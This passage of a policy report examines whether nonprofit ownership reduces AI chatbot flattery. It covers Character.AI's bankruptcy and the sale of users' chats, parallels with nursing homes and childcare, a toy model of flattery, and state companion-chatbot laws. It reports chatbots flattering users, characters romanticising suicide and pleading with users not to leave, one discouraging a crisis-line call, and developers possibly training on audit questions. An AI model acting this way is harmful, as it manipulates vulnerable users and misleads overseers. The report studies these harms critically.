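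Testing 14 models rather than five doesn't solve this problem, because models from the same company share staff, data and training methods. Testing more developers would help. If three of seven developers were mission-bound or nonprofit, the chance that they would take the top three places by luck would be one in 35. But a single bad model could keep them from taking all three, and the developers would still differ in size, customers and the convictions of their founders.

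Comparing OpenAI before and after its restructuring wouldn't isolate the effect of ownership either. Joynt and colleagues could study 237 hospitals that became for-profit, whereas OpenAI is one company. The Foundation also kept control, and OpenAI introduced adverts and several new models within about a year. If ChatGPT flattered people more or less after October 2025, the restructuring, the adverts or the new models could be the reason.

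A better approach might be to compare models that share a starting point. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on a pretrained model from Meta, and Meta trained its own chatbot from the same model. Any difference in flattery between the two must come from what each developer did afterwards. The comparison would still cover only one nonprofit and one company, and Tülu 3 may have learned some flattery from the commercial models that wrote many of its example answers.

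## What happens when a companion company fails or is sold

Someone who talks to the same AI character every night depends on its owner, who can change how the character talks, raise the price or close the app. An owner that runs out of money may also sell the app, along with everything the user has told it. Character.AI reached that point in late 2026.

### From a $1 billion valuation to bankruptcy

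Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public the next year. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and paid to license the company's technology. Press reports put the deal at about $2.7 billion, much of which went to buying out the early investors. Those investors therefore made money from the company two years before it failed.

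Character.AI was popular with children from the start. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. Soon afterwards, reporters found that some characters romanticised suicide and that one tried to talk a reporter out of contacting a crisis line (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

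Other families also sued, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several cases, including two over teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports further settlements that July, which still needed a judge's approval. Because these cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

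Kentucky and Pennsylvania also brought cases against the company. Kentucky's Attorney General accused it of designing characters to put engagement above children's wellbeing, and Pennsylvania's Department of State objected to characters that posed as health professionals. The company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually ended them.

### What computing cost and what users brought in

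Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of the company's finances. The table combines figures from that account, as reported in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Computing cost per month | Revenue in a month of that period |
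|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions (January) |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from adverts, which were new (July) |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | $5.3 million in total: $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from adverts (August) |

The company cut its computing bill by about half by renting cheaper chips and adapting models that other developers had released, instead of building its own. Its August revenue was its highest ever, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On these figures, it would probably have lost money even if computing had been free, because it also had to pay for staff, lawyers and other expenses.

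Adams told the court that about 12 million people used the app each month, for an average of two hours a day. Few apps hold their users for so long, and the characters often pleaded with people not to leave. Yet the company was not profitable. It earned only about 44 cents per user in August, while computing alone cost about 58 cents per user in an average month of 2026.

Koebler reports that Character.AI blamed its legal costs for part of its trouble but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Bigger rivals have similar computing costs, but they can raise new money or draw on profits from other products, and by October 2026 Character.AI could do neither.

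### The auction

A company in this kind of bankruptcy can sell its assets free of most old debts and claims, if a judge approves. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that an investment bank approached 28 potential buyers for Character.ai's assets and initially received one offer, which was unusable. The bank thought the lawsuits and the regulators' interest had put buyers off. Disney offered $20 million, but only for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. If nobody bought the app itself, it would close.

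On 14 November the company named an opening bidder for the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some debts. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

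The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the next day that Smirks and Pangs had won. It valued the winning bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Some newspapers gave the price as $24.7 million, which is only the cash portion, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or so may consist largely of debts the buyer will take on, as in its opening bid, but the company has not itemised it.

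Faisal (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, that the sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. If the deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app for $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration.

Octave's fund would be paying about as much cash for the business as it had been losing every three months. To break even without cutting costs, the business would have to earn well over twice as much from each user. The fund could show more adverts or charge more, or it could cut costs by switching to cheaper models. Users who are attached to a character would find it hard to refuse these changes.

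### Who inherits the conversations

Character.AI holds chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also include IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to flagged users. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

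In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they set nine conditions and that the company's draft contract for bidders included none of them. By late November the coalition had grown to 42. It wanted the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

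The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November shows why the states were worried. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent. The order also had to free the buyer from liability for anything that happened between users and characters before the sale. People harmed before then would have to seek compensation from what was left of the bankrupt company, or from someone else, such as Google. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards.

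The objections seem to have had some effect. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. It didn't say why, but this is close to what the states had asked for. The exclusion may still miss children who lied about their age. It may also miss chats that adult users wrote when they were children, which the states also wanted to protect.

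The company also denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats were moving with the app so that people could keep their characters, and that the buyer would maintain its safety and privacy standards. Many users probably do want to keep their characters. Deleting the chats would protect their privacy, but a companion that has lost two years of conversations may no longer work well as a companion. The judge could still make the sale conditional on asking each user whether to transfer or delete their chats, which would suit both those who want to keep their companion and those who would rather have their data deleted.

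### How charities took over a failed childcare chain

In Australia, nonprofits rescued much of ABC Learning, a failed childcare company whose customers could not easily go elsewhere. The company listed on the Australian stock market in 2001 and grew by buying other centres. By early 2008 it provided at least 30% of the country's childcare places, and half or more in Victoria and Queensland, according to Cleveland. It also owned centres in the United States, Britain and New Zealand.

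ABC had borrowed to pay for much of this growth, and it collapsed in November 2008, when it had more than 1,000 centres in Australia. Parents still needed child care, so the federal government paid A$22 million to keep unprofitable centres open until the end of the year. Dozens of centres closed and other operators took over some of the rest. Four charities then formed a nonprofit, Goodstart, which agreed in late 2009 to buy more than 650 of the centres for about A$95 million.

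Goodstart could not sell shares to pay for them, so it borrowed from a bank, the government and private lenders. The private lenders lent about A$22.5 million at 12% annual interest. Interest at that rate can cost a nonprofit as much as dividends would, though lenders, unlike shareholders, do not elect the board.

The purchase kept the centres open, but it is hard to tell whether it improved them. Australia introduced its national quality ratings only in 2012, so ABC's centres have no comparable scores. Goodstart had also bought centres that the receivers thought could cover their costs, so a simple comparison with the old chain would be unfair.

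A similar rescue of Character.AI would have been much harder. Goodstart's centres had fees and government childcare subsidies to cover their costs, whereas a nonprofit that bought Character.AI would have needed about $100 million a year to cover the company's losses. Children at an ABC centre could go back to the same rooms and mostly the same staff, but a companion's new owner can keep its name and picture while replacing the model behind it, and users may feel they are talking to someone else.

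### What the law would change for a nonprofit

If Character.AI had been a charitable nonprofit, American law would have committed its assets to its stated purpose. In many states, a nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it sells most of its assets. When it closes, whatever is left after it has paid its debts must go to a similar purpose. Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, but not a nonprofit. A nonprofit that files voluntarily must still follow state law when it transfers property.

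The attorneys general relied on privacy, consumer protection and chatbot laws against Character.AI. With a nonprofit, they could also have intervened to ask whether handing intimate chats to an investment fund served the purpose for which people had donated. They might have been able to do so before the nonprofit signed a contract.

These rules protect the value of the assets better than they protect users. A nonprofit could sell its app at a fair price, spend the money on its mission and leave its users with an investor-owned company. Regulators have often allowed nonprofit hospitals to convert this way, and OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have given its nonprofit money in place of control. Creditors are also paid first, so an insolvent nonprofit may have nothing left for its mission. Users would be safer if the nonprofit had promised to delete their chats, or let them take copies,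 before any sale.

### Running out of money without shareholders

A nonprofit has the same computing bills as a company but fewer ways to pay them. Character.AI spent about $166 million on computing in 2024, more than it had raised from investors the year before and over three times Crisis Text Line's income in 2020. A nonprofit would have had to cover that with donations, loans or its own surplus, and banks are reluctant to lend to an app that rents its computers and so has little collateral.

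But a nonprofit companion could operate with far fewer than 12 million users. At Character.AI's 2026 cost of 58 cents per user per month, computing for 100,000 people would come to about $700,000 a year, which a medium-sized charity could raise. The nonprofit would grow more slowly, and if it failed, far fewer people would lose their companion.

Nonprofits may also keep services running longer when demand falls. In *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry* (2003), Henry Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied how American hospitals responded as patients needed fewer overnight stays. For-profit hospitals cut capacity most readily, followed by public hospitals and religious nonprofits. Secular nonprofits were the slowest. They had no shareholders to demand that they close half-empty wards and pay out the money.

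Economists usually regard such slowness as waste, because the money tied up in empty wards could do more good elsewhere. For someone who depends on a companion, the same slowness could mean several more years with it, or at least time to prepare for losing it. However, a hospital that owns its building can run half-empty for years at little extra cost, while an AI service that rents its computers has to pay for them every month. Its owner may have to shut it down within weeks of running out of money, even if nobody there wants to.

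## Where the care evidence carries over to AI and where it does not

Care and AI services close at different speeds when the money runs out. They also differ in other ways, some of which affect whether nonprofit owners are likely to treat AI users better.

### Cutting care and adding flattery

Good care in a nursing home is expensive, so an owner can gain by providing less of it. For example, private equity firms cut nursing assistants' hours after buying homes, and deaths rose. A chatbot, by contrast, needs about as much computing to praise a business plan as to criticise it, so flattery saves the company nothing. The company gains only if flattered users come back more often, subscribe or see more adverts. Hospices are a closer parallel because they earn more from longer stays.

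Flattery may also be less risky for the owner. A family that finds out a home has been sedating their mother will be angry and may warn other families, while someone who finds out that a chatbot flatters them may not mind much. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the ban on paying out profits only strengthens an owner's existing reasons to treat customers well, such as conscience and reputation. Both reasons may be weak if customers are happy and rate the app highly.

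Other AI harms are more like those in care homes. The provider of a care agent can save money by switching to a cheaper model that tracks medicines less reliably, testing less before a release, or not having anyone read the transcripts. A son who bought the device for his mother probably wouldn't notice these cuts. The evidence on hidden cuts in nursing homes is most relevant here, although the savings may be smaller than in nursing homes, since reviewing the chatbot Tessa's transcripts took researchers little time.

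### Local homes and software that anyone can use

Most people choose a nursing home near where they live. Cho and Zhu report that half of nursing-home stays in California were within 12.8 miles of the resident's previous home. A good nonprofit home in Fresno is little help to a family in San Diego, and the home needs more nurses as it admits more residents.

An AI tutor can serve students anywhere, and each new student adds only computing and support costs. A good nonprofit tutor could therefore reach far more people than a good nonprofit nursing home. It might also avoid some of the trade-off that Cho and Zhu found between quality and access, since a candid answer costs no more to produce than a flattering one.

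Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites a count of 337 companion apps that were earning money in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. The top 10% took 89% of the revenue. Launching a companion app is evidently easy, but attracting many paying users is hard, and a nonprofit would face the same difficulty. Mistakes also spread faster in software. A single bad update to ChatGPT can affect hundreds of millions of people, whereas a bad manager harms the residents of one nursing home.

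Nonprofits may get extra work from committed nurses, but this advantage may largely disappear with AI companions, which run the same hours whoever owns them. Ownership could still affect the motivation of the engineers and the people who review conversations.

The distance method doesn't carry over either, because distance doesn't affect which chatbot people use. But researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots, which is hardly possible with nursing homes. The effect of ownership could therefore be easier to measure in AI than in care, once there are enough nonprofit products to test.

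### Residents who can't leave and users who don't want to

Unhappy nursing-home residents often stay because moving is exhausting and may make them sicker, whereas AI users can delete an app in seconds.

The freedom to switch protects users only if they leave when a product is bad for them. A resident may know that the care is poor but be unable to go elsewhere, whereas a chatbot user can leave but may see no reason to. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many participants considered the flattering chatbot fair. Competition can therefore fail both groups. Complaints and cancellations are also a poor guide to how much harm flattery does, because users may not object to flattery that harms them.

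Tutors and care agents are more like nursing homes in this respect. A woman with dementia can't easily replace a device that her county pays for, and a pupil has to use the tutor the school bought. The person who could cancel sees few of the conversations. Hansmann's argument should therefore apply better to these products than to a companion that an adult chooses and pays for.

### What conversation records can show

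Inspectors can't go back and watch how staff treated a nursing-home resident on a given night, but an AI provider can often retrieve every word of past conversations and use software to search them for flattery or pleas for the user to stay. Aspects of quality that are hidden in nursing homes are therefore much easier to check in AI, at least for the provider.

JCOTS observes that technology companies closely guard their data and test reports, so governments and independent researchers have to gather their own evidence slowly and often indirectly. They can still test a product by posing as users, as De Freitas and colleagues did to see how companion apps respond to goodbyes. But that doesn't show how the product treats someone who has confided in it for two years, and giving an auditor that person's conversations would invade their privacy.

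Providers may also learn to raise their test scores without improving quality. Cho and Zhu cite research in health care and education in which published report cards had mixed results, partly because providers did this. An AI developer could do it efficiently by training its model on the test questions. Auditors would need to keep some questions secret and change them regularly. They would also need to follow users for some time, since the records may not show what users did later, such as whether someone apologised to his sister after the chatbot took his side.

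### A model of deliberate and accidental flattery

Glaeser and Shleifer's model concerns owners who save money by lowering quality. With a small change, it also applies to owners who earn money by flattering people. The version below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

Let s be the amount of flattery that an owner deliberately builds into a chatbot. Each unit brings in revenue of r because flattered users stay longer. As in the original model, the owner values each dollar of this at d, which is 1 for a for-profit and less than 1 for a nonprofit. Flattery may also bring the owner other benefits worth g per unit, for example if a funder rewards high usage. Finally, owners dislike flattering people or worry about their reputation, and this cost grows faster as flattery increases. The owner's net benefit is:

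d·r·s + g·s − b·s²/2

One more unit of flattery adds d·r + g to the owner's benefit and b·s to the cost. The owner stops when the two are equal, which gives:

s = (d·r + g)/b

| Owner | d | r | g | b | Flattery chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nonprofit whose grants reward usage | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| For-profit whose owner dislikes flattery twice as much | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
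| Either form, if flattery earns nothing | 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ban on paying out profits halves flattery in this example, but a grant that rewards usage cancels the effect. Ownership makes no difference if flattery brings in no revenue, as when a school pays a fixed fee and can't easily switch to another tutor.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame many of AI's risks on an economy that pursues endless growth. They propose "satisficing", which means aiming for enough of something rather than as much as possible. Their argument is about whole economies and offers no evidence on nonprofit owners, but a funder could apply the idea to a grant by paying a tutoring nonprofit for getting students to practise for 30 minutes a week and nothing for any time beyond that. In the model, g would then be zero once students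 reached 30 minutes.

Training can also make a chatbot flatter people without anyone intending it. Suppose this adds 3 units of flattery under either owner, and neither owner measures it. Flattery then rises from 4 units to 7 for users of the for-profit chatbot, and from 2 to 5 for users of the nonprofit one. The difference is still 2 units, but the nonprofit's users now get 29% less flattery than the for-profit's users, instead of 50% less.

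If the owners measure the accidental flattery, they can adjust the total. The for-profit owner wants 4 units and already has 3, so it adds 1. The nonprofit wants 2, so it removes 1. Both chatbots then flatter people less than before, and the nonprofit's users again get half as much flattery as the for-profit's. Ownership therefore matters most when owners measure flattery, because even a well-meaning nonprofit can't remove flattery it doesn't know about.

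In the model, every unit of flattery earns the same amount, which is probably wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked an ordinary chatbot slightly more than a very flattering one, so beyond some point extra flattery may lose money. Some nonprofit managers may also value revenue as much as an investor does, because they want to expand.

### Do users know who owns the service?

Nonprofits can charge more for quality that buyers can't see only if buyers recognise them as nonprofits and expect better service from them. Permut's poll and Mocan's study of childcare suggest that many buyers don't.

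The evidence from nursing homes is a little more favourable. Cho and Zhu estimate that Californian residents prefer nonprofit homes, after allowing for differences in price and nursing. But they infer this from the homes people chose, and didn't ask whether people knew who owned the homes. Families may simply have liked the better equipment and rooms that nonprofits seem to provide, which the data don't measure.

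AI users have less information about who owns a product. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's for-profit company, so people who consider ChatGPT nonprofit and people who consider it commercial are both partly right. Companion apps can be even harder to identify. Rijo describes an AI girlfriend app whose app-store identifier suggests it is a QR-code scanner.

If users can't tell who owns an AI companion, a nonprofit can't charge more for its companion because of its status. But a state agency buying care agents or a school district buying tutors can look up a supplier's legal form before signing a contract, so nonprofit status is a more useful signal for those products than for companions.

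### Can nonprofit rivals improve for-profit products?

Nonprofits might also help people who never use them. In *Competitive Spillovers Across Non-Profit and For-Profit Nursing Homes* (2003), David Grabowski and Richard Hirth found that a larger nonprofit share of a local market improved the quality of its for-profit homes. They designed their method to allow for the possibility that nonprofits tend to open where all the homes are better.

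One explanation is that families who can't judge care choose nonprofit homes because they trust them. For-profit homes are then left with customers who can judge care, and must provide good care to keep them. In Cho and Zhu's model, however, nonprofits avoid direct competition by attracting residents who care more about quality, which could leave for-profit homes under less pressure to improve.

The trust explanation applies only where users recognise the nonprofits and those nonprofits have a substantial share of the market. Neither condition seems to hold for AI companions at present. A nonprofit could instead influence companies by publishing models and training methods that they can copy at little cost. The Allen Institute for AI's published models, for example, have already helped researchers study how flattery develops.

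But flaws can spread in the same way. If the institute's models learned to flatter from commercial chatbots' answers, the for-profit products made the nonprofit ones worse.

### Renting a model from a company

Few nonprofits can afford to train a leading model, so many rent one from a company and pay for each answer. Khan Academy, for example, built Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4.

A nonprofit can change a lot about a rented model. It writes the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and can tell it to ask questions rather than give answers. It decides whether the app shows adverts, sends notifications or remembers earlier conversations. It can also have a second model check each reply before the user sees it. Cheng and colleagues made one chatbot approve of people's actions and another disapprove just by changing their instructions, so a nonprofit should have considerable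 control over flattery, at least in short conversations.

A provider that rents a model usually can't change how the supplier trained it. Suppose the rented model comes with 3 units of accidental flattery. The nonprofit in the example above wants only 2, but if its instructions can remove at most half a unit, its users get 2.5. A for-profit app that rents the same model and wants 4 can easily add the extra unit by telling the model to be warmer.

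The supplier may also replace the model with a version that behaves differently. A nonprofit therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes, and its contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of changes, as NEDA's dispute with Tessa's supplier shows.

A nonprofit can avoid unexpected changes by downloading a free model and running its own copy, which it can also train further. But it then needs engineers and computers, and it may still have to remove flattery the model has already learned.

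Each extra message costs the nonprofit money, which has the advantage of giving it a reason to keep conversations short, unless its funders reward usage.

### Laws that apply to every owner

American states license and inspect nursing homes. Cho and Zhu report that Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York also capped for-profit homes' profits at 5% of expenses, and that New York considered banning new for-profit homes.

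Chatbot laws regulate the product rather than the owner. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), for example, applies to any person or entity that offers a companion chatbot in the state, with no exemption for nonprofits.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine will take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system and to refer suicidal users to help. Neither requirement addresses engagement, but ten of the laws also have special protections for minors, which generally include limits on manipulating them into staying.

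A July 2025 California Assembly draft of *SB 243*, the state's first companion law, would have required providers to take reasonable steps against encouraging people to use a chatbot more or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals. The final law left this out. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that it lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted. According to a California Senate summary, the law requires a reminder to take a break every three hours if the provider knows that the user is a minor. A minor who chatted for two hours a day, the average for Character.AI users, would never see this reminder.

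In September 2026, California replaced these rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the new law. New York's governor signed a broader ban in October. The table compares the laws' rules for minors.

| Law | Start date | Flattery | Keeping users in the app |
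|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No rule | Reminder to take a break every three hours |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, with notifications off. Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Ban on flattery and sycophancy | Ban on replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety rules |
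| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Reasonable measures against excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use | Reasonable measures against simulated distress or guilt when the user wants to leave |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations meant to maximise time spent | Reasonable measures against simulated distress or attempts to arouse guilt when the user wants to leave |

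The strictest rule on flattery is in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), but it doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so a court may have to decide when encouragement counts as either. The law covers most chatbots that hold continuing conversations and has no clear exemption for AI tutors. If a tutor tells a 12-year-old she is brilliant after every wrong answer, it could cost its owner up to $25,000 per violation. Washington exempts educational tools that stick to the curriculum.

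The rules on goodbyes target the crudest appeals to stay, not the most effective one in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was the promise of "one more thing". Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) doesn't clearly ban that tactic. Washington and California might be able to stop it under their rules against discouraging breaks.

California may also have a gap in its protections for minors next year. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties begin six months later. As written, the law seems to end the old reminders for minors in January, before the new time limits begin.

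Adults get much less protection than minors. California and New York require companies to check users' ages or treat everyone as a minor, so some adults may benefit when a company skips the checks. Otherwise, the rules on flattery and goodbyes don't cover a lonely 50-year-old or an 85-year-old with a care agent. Oregon's law also excludes software that supports residents' care in a facility. In Virginia, JCOTS has only proposed that the state require companies to make it easy for users of any age to leave a chat and to offer a default version of each chatbot with limited sycophancy.

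### Who will enforce the rules?

Attorneys general will enforce many of the new laws, and JCOTS expects a shortage of resources to make enforcement difficult. It adds that companies might argue that chatbot replies are protected speech.

Some of these laws give users more power than they have over a company's mission. Under Oregon's law, people who suffer an injury or a financial loss can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In California, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. New York's law relies on the attorney general, who can ask a court to make a company pay damages or destroy data it obtained unlawfully. States can also use older laws. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026.

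Adam's Law also requires independent audits, which could uncover flattery that the provider missed. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general can request an auditor's report but must keep it confidential. The attorney general will publish a general report on the audits each year from 2028. Parents may therefore still be unable to compare two companions before choosing one.

A fine should reduce flattery under any owner, though perhaps not by the same amount. In the model above, suppose each unit of deliberate flattery costs an average of 2 in fines. The for-profit owner then chooses 2 units instead of 4, and the ordinary nonprofit chooses 1 instead of 2. The nonprofit whose grants reward usage drops only from 4 to 3, because its managers count each dollar lost as half a dollar and the fine doesn't change the terms of their grants. A real nonprofit with little money in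 reserve might fear a large fine more than the managers in this model do.

Because the laws start on different dates, researchers can test their effects. Before and after 1 January 2027, they could pose as 16-year-olds in Oregon and in a state without such a law, and send the same goodbyes to the same apps. If only the replies in Oregon changed, the law would be the likely reason, since each app would still have the same owner. If a company changed its replies nationwide, the comparison would be less useful, but the change would protect children in more states.
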